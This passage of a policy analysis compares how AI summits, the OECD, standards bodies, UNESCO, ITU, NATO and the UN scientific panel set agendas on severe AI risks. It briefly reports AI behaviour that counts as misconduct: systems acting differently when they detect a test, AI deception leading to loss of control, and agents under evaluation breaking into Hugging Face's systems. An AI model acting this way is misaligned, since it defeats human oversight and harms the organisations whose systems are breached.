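Unlike UNESCO, the AI summits have no permanent secretariat or founding treaty. A government volunteers to host the next summit, chooses the themes and drafts the statement.

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on the most capable models and on risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that such models could do catastrophic harm. South Korea co-hosted the next summit with Britain in May 2024 and widened the themes to safety, innovation and inclusivity. At that summit, 16 companies made commitments on the safety of their most advanced models.

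France's AI Action Summit, in February 2025, had five tracks: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. A year later, India held the AI Impact Summit around what the OECD describes as three pillars: People, Planet and Progress. Among the risks on the common list, the series shifted its focus from misuse and system safety towards socioeconomic harms, and it spent a growing share of the time on benefits.

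The themes match what the host governments wanted elsewhere. Two of France's tracks, work and innovation, are subjects that the Paris centre had handled for GPAI since 2020. An organisation's mandate cannot explain why a government's preferences stayed the same from one venue to another. The host's themes also spread to other bodies. GPAI's council met in New Delhi during the Indian summit, and its co-chairs' summary adopted the summit's language of inclusive growth and promised tools for one of its projects.

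Some participating governments changed as well as the host. Britain elected a new government between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the United States inaugurated a new president three weeks before Paris. Neither country signed the French statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A second British summit in 2025 would probably not have repeated the first, so some of the drift away from safety came from a change of attitude in several governments at once.

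The scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, hardly changed its subject while the theme of the summits changed three times. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and its secretariat was at the British institute. A fixed task and standing staff appear to have kept it on subject, though having the same chair would have helped too.

### How far each case reaches

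| Case | What changed | What stayed much the same | Other changes in the same period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI's merger | Who drafts, approves and pays | The secretariat's home; the original members | Generative AI; 15 more members; a new US government |
| UNESCO | Membership of the largest economy | Mandate, staff and, after 2021, the adopted text | ChatGPT, shortly before the US return |
| AI summits | The host government and its themes | Most of the main participants | New governments in Britain and the United States |

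GPAI's experience is evidence that control over drafting and approval affects the form of the work, and probably some of its subjects. How a different host would have used the same control at GPAI is unknown, because members never tried a secretariat outside the OECD. The summits and the G20's rotating presidencies show how freely a government in the chair can choose the themes, but they are weak evidence about the OECD or ITU.

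UNESCO's experience so far shows only that an established AI programme survived the return of its largest member. The American exit at the end of December 2026 will be more informative if researchers record the current programme now. UNESCO put the American share of its total budget at about 8% in 2025. If every part of the AI work shrinks by a similar amount, the lost money would be enough to explain it. If staff drop some subjects and expand others, the likelier explanation is that the United States had been holding some subjects back or keeping others going.

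## How different hosts treat severe risks from advanced AI

None of the OECD, ISO, IEC, ITU, UNESCO or NATO was founded to address severe risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping someone build a biological weapon or humans losing control of AI. An organisation that takes up these risks has to fit them into work it already does. Its usual way of working is therefore easier to see in how it treats these risks than in how it treats a subject like jobs, which the OECD would have studied anyway.

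### Scenarios, thresholds and company reports at the OECD

The OECD began addressing severe risks through forecasting. The co-chairs of its Expert Group on AI Futures are Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long argued that advanced AI could escape human control; Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics; and Michael Schönstein of the German Chancellery. In its first year, the group considered more than 100 possible benefits, risks and policies. Its November 2024 paper listed ten priority benefits and ten priority risks, including cyberattacks, concentrated power and poor methods for aligning AI with human preferences.

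On 14 November 2024 the group met to plan its next projects. According to the OECD summary, the head of GPAI's Tokyo centre proposed analysing AI agents, studying "red lines" for AI in high-risk industries, and collecting good practice on making AI safe by design. Members welcomed the ideas but broadly agreed that the group should concentrate on what it did best, building scenarios. Scenarios suit a divided group because experts who disagree about how likely a future is can still help to describe it. One member suggested publishing the spread of opinions on disputed questions instead of seeking a consensus.

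The agents project went ahead, but the six projects that GPAI's co-chairs named in February 2026 did not include one on red lines. The scenarios reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on new OECD research for its forecasts. Governments commissioned the report, a review of the science, at the Bletchley summit.

Participants at the same meeting heard early results from an OECD survey and public consultation on thresholds. A threshold is a level of risk, capability or computing power at which a developer or government must take further action, such as running extra tests or delaying a release. The survey covered 166 members of the OECD's expert network, and 45 people or organisations answered the consultation. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that different purposes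 need different thresholds, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They disagreed about what should happen when a system crosses a threshold, which is the part that would bind a company. Some experts at the meeting doubted that thresholds were always the right tool. They reasoned that a speed limit works because danger rises sharply above a certain speed, and that nobody has shown that AI risk behaves that way in every setting.

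The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework has gone further than either of these projects. In October 2023 the G7 published a code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. Developers are meant to look for specific dangers, including help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it in February 2025. By April, 20 organisations had published answers, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary and companies write their own answers.

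The code is much more explicit about severe risks than the OECD's own Recommendation, which mentions only misuse and undesired behaviour in general terms. But the G7 governments wrote the code and chose the OECD to collect the reports. The OECD added a common format that lets readers compare answers, much as it did for AI incidents. The reporting framework is therefore weak evidence that the OECD's members as a whole wanted to work on these dangers, and better evidence that its staff make whatever they receive comparable.

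### Can consensus standards keep up?

The SC 42 publication that comes closest to addressing loss of control is ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It covers whether an operator can observe a system's state and how control passes between the system and a person. This approach suits a self-driving vehicle or a factory robot, but it fits less well with a system that behaves differently when it detects a test. The UN's new expert body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), describes this as one of the problems in its preliminary report.

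Critics of relying on standards bodies first object that they are slow. An ISO standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double five to nine times in three years, so the systems on sale when a standard is published could handle tasks at least 30 times longer than those its drafters had in mind.

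The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025, so the European Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice instead of waiting for standards bodies. The experts finished it in about ten months. The code's safety chapter covers loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

A good standard can stay current because it describes a procedure rather than a particular model. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company assesses its risks and records its decisions, and these steps still apply when a new model comes out. ISO also has quicker types of document for urgent subjects. But a company could follow such a procedure faithfully and still release a dangerous model, because the company decides how much risk to accept.

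The lack of proven methods may be a bigger obstacle than speed. Standards usually describe methods that already work, and the UN panel concluded that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are still lacking. In the meantime, standards bodies could agree on how to run and report tests. The panel observed that the leading developers have begun to hold back models that cross risk thresholds, but that each developer sets its own thresholds, with no standard evaluation or outside check. A common test would help with that, even if governments had to decide what result was unacceptable.

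### ITU, UNESCO and NATO

ITU has approached AI governance mainly as a question of who takes part. In July 2025 it held a dialogue on the subject with 53 UN entities. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) described the dialogue's aim as "inclusive, trusted, and innovative" governance. Al Mesmar runs the United Arab Emirates' telecoms regulator, and Bouverot was France's special envoy for AI and had organised the Paris summit. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) reprints their summary as a possible input to the UN's Global Dialogue. It also quotes ITU's deputy head, who saw a "huge hunger" for inclusive governance, including access to skills. The report also covers safety, and ITU's group on agents may bring the organisation closer to questions of control.

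In their 2021 Recommendation, UNESCO's members treated control of AI as a matter of human responsibility. People may choose to hand control to an AI system in limited contexts, but that choice remains theirs. The text therefore covers a hospital giving too much authority to software better than it covers software taking authority without permission. In 2026, three UNESCO officials served as rapporteurs for the UN panel's report, which does address software taking authority in this way.

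NATO's principle of governability includes the ability to switch off AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The alliance might address AI-designed pathogens in its separate defence policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the allies renewed in 2022, or in the unpublished part of its AI strategy.

### One chair, two assessments

Yoshua Bengio's work offers an unusually good comparison of one expert under two hosts. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, and co-chairs the UN panel, which released its preliminary report on 1 July. Both reports review existing research for governments without recommending specific policies.

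| | International AI Safety Report 2026 | UN panel's preliminary report |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by | Governments at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | A writing team led by the chair | 40 experts from 37 countries, appointed by the Assembly |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Montreal institute that Bengio founded | UN technology office, with staff from ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies |
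| Final responsibility | The chair | A broad consensus of the members |
| Scope | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven areas |
| Loss of control | A section of eight pages | A paragraph in a section on agents, with shorter mentions elsewhere |
| Biological and chemical misuse | A section of seven pages | One entry in a list of evidence gaps |

Severe risks, including cyberattacks, take up 22 of the 52 pages on risk in the *International AI Safety Report*. The UN panel covers seven areas, including economics, human rights, culture and child safety, as well as uses of AI in health, schools and farming. It covers severe risk in most detail in a box on cyberattacks, which describes AI models finding software flaws that human reviewers had missed for decades. Unlike biological misuse, this danger already has plenty of published evidence.

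The panel gives severe risks more weight in the executive summary than in the chapters. In the summary, it warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The officials quoted in the press release from the United Nations (2026) emphasized different risks. Bengio spoke of catastrophic harm caused by AI itself or by malicious users. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, spoke of risks to societies, to security and "to our species". Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, whose office coordinates the secretariat, talked about workers losing jobs and countries that depend on systems built without them in mind.

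### What the commissions explain

Much of the difference between the two reports comes from what governments asked for. The Bletchley governments had stressed the dangers of frontier AI. The General Assembly asked for opportunities as well as risks, and limited the panel to the "non-military domain". The panel took this limit to exclude chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military. Its remit therefore covers a terrorist group that uses AI to design a toxin, but not an army that does so.

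The commission only partly explains what the *International AI Safety Report* covers, because the scope changed while the commission stayed the same. The 2025 edition also covered bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 edition dropped them and concentrated on "emerging risks". Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly so that the report would complement the UN panel. Because they state this aim themselves, it is one of the clearest cases of specialisation in the evidence.

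Another possible reason is a change at Britain's AI Safety Institute, which supplies most of the report's secretariat. When Britain renamed the institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. Planning for the 2026 edition ran from that month until July. The General Assembly did not set up the panel until late August, although governments had promised one the year before. The dates fit either explanation, and both may be true.

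Control by a lead state explains less. The United States voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members in February 2026, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists China but not the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. The panel and the report still both warned of catastrophic harm. Britain, which pays for much of the report, is more likely to have influence over it than the United States.

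The UN secretariat's influence is harder to judge. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments meant to limit the UN to administrative and logistical support. He attributes this to UN agencies competing for mandates as donations shrink. Governments were also unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's technology office, yet that office now coordinates it. Developing countries wanted governments to have some link to the panel and more say over nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

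Seven of the report's nine rapporteurs came from UNESCO, ITU and the UN human rights office. The report has chapters on human rights and on culture and children, which look like the work of those three bodies. But the UN says the secretariat does not direct the science, and the three people who helped with drafting answered to the panel on content. The panel's own members could also account for those chapters.

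The UN's influence as host is clearest in what its panel wrote about institutions. The panel called SC 42, the OECD's partnership, the AI summits and other forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and described a UN-based platform as a promising way to hold a continuous discussion. An OECD panel would probably have found a different gap. Yet Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the panel's definition of AI to wording from two rivals, the OECD and the EU, and objects that the new version removes the people who design the systems. If he is right about the source, the OECD's influence on how other bodies define AI extends well beyond its own members.

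### The case for experts and chairs

The panel's members may shape its agenda more than the host does. The UN report offers some unusually direct evidence for this, because it draws on members' own research. Its claim that over 1,000 languages are ready for better AI support comes from a paper co-written by Anna Korhonen, a member from Finland. A full-page box on why fluent text is not always true adapts an article by Bernhard Schölkopf, a member from Germany. A section on how AI erodes "shared reality" fits Ressa's long work on disinformation. The report also adopts the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report*, in which governments that wait for proof may act too late and those that act early may choose the wrong remedy. Schölkopf and the Brazilian computer scientist Teresa Ludermir worked on both reports, as members of the UN panel and as senior advisers to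 the *International AI Safety Report*.

Bengio's concerns have appeared under several hosts. He was one of the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the European code. He also sits on the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, which is separate from the panel. In a brief listed by United Nations University, that board warns that deception by AI can lead to loss of control, and it cites Bengio's work. The UN, the European Commission and the Bletchley governments therefore did not all notice the same danger independently.

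The panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, strengthens this reading. The July report's list of likely subjects for briefs included the environment, child safety, governance tools, space and financial markets, but not loss of control. Then, over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the panel made this its first subject. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

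The incident explains the timing, but a panel with different members might have read it differently. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, ask why the panel chose this case and framed it around agents. They argue that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical puzzle about the model, and they criticise the panel as opaque. The UN's summary does begin with the ordinary explanation, that someone overlooked basic cybersecurity. It then describes a graver concern, that current training methods tend to produce agents with goals of their own. The dispute is therefore about emphasis, which the choice of experts would influence. A panel led by specialists in corporate liability could have reversed the order of the two points using the same facts.

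The experts are probably not the whole explanation. In the July report, Bengio had to find a consensus among 40 people, and severe risks got a small share of the pages. Hosts also decide how experts are chosen. The General Assembly selected its 40 from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, considering region, gender and discipline, as Shein (2026) reports in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The panel then elected its own co-chairs. For the *International AI Safety Report*, governments nominate advisers who give only technical feedback, while the chair leads the writing team. Most of its 24 members work at American or British institutions, several of which specialise in severe risks.

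The two procedures also treat companies differently. The *International AI Safety Report* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among its reviewers, and the writers decide what to do with their comments. Governments tried to shield the UN panel from the industry, but Oweke points out that four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms.

Choosing experts is therefore one way a host shapes an agenda. The experts have the most influence over choices that the mandate leaves open, such as the subject of a short brief. By 20 November, the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* was presenting another of the panel's briefs, on how countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models. Capacity-building had not been on the July list either, but it is the subject that most UN members care about.

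### How governments took up the findings in Geneva

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in the same resolution as the panel, which has to present its findings at every meeting of the Dialogue. Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the panel had an hour on the first morning, straight after the opening ceremony. Governments then spoke for two hours under the heading "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all".

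The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegates acknowledged the growing gap, also described in the panel's report, between what AI can do and how well anyone can manage its risks. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, alongside opportunities, unequal access and human rights. But the themes came out of consultations that began in January, before the panel had met, so its report could do little to shape the meeting's structure.

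The statements that governments brought with them were mostly about subjects other than severe risks. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, identified universal access to AI as one theme that suited the UN and might produce commitments. Participants were divided on human rights. The EU, Australia and Uruguay invoked them, but the statement from the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. The paper found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

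In their September summary, the co-chairs saw views converging on four points, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*: AI holds promise if governments weigh its risks, divides in infrastructure and skills need to be closed, human rights and especially children need protection, and countries need to cooperate. Loss of control is not among the four. Delegates may have discussed it at length without agreeing, since the summary also records differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

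The same resolution created the panel and the Dialogue, and they share much of a secretariat. Yet in the same year, the panel devoted its first brief to loss of control, while the governments converged on access, rights and cooperation. The difference must come largely from who took part and what their roles were. Scientists serving in a personal capacity can focus on the danger that worries them most, whereas delegates speak for governments, most of which will buy advanced AI rather than build it. For a country with few data centres, missing out on AI is the more immediate risk. The difference counts against the view that UN staff set the agenda, because largely the same staff served both bodies.

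The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027 and will use the panel's next annual report as its scientific input. Its co-chairs, Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must also lead talks among governments on priority areas for AI governance, in time for a UN review in September 2027. The panel can raise loss of control with the delegates again, but only governments can make it a priority area.
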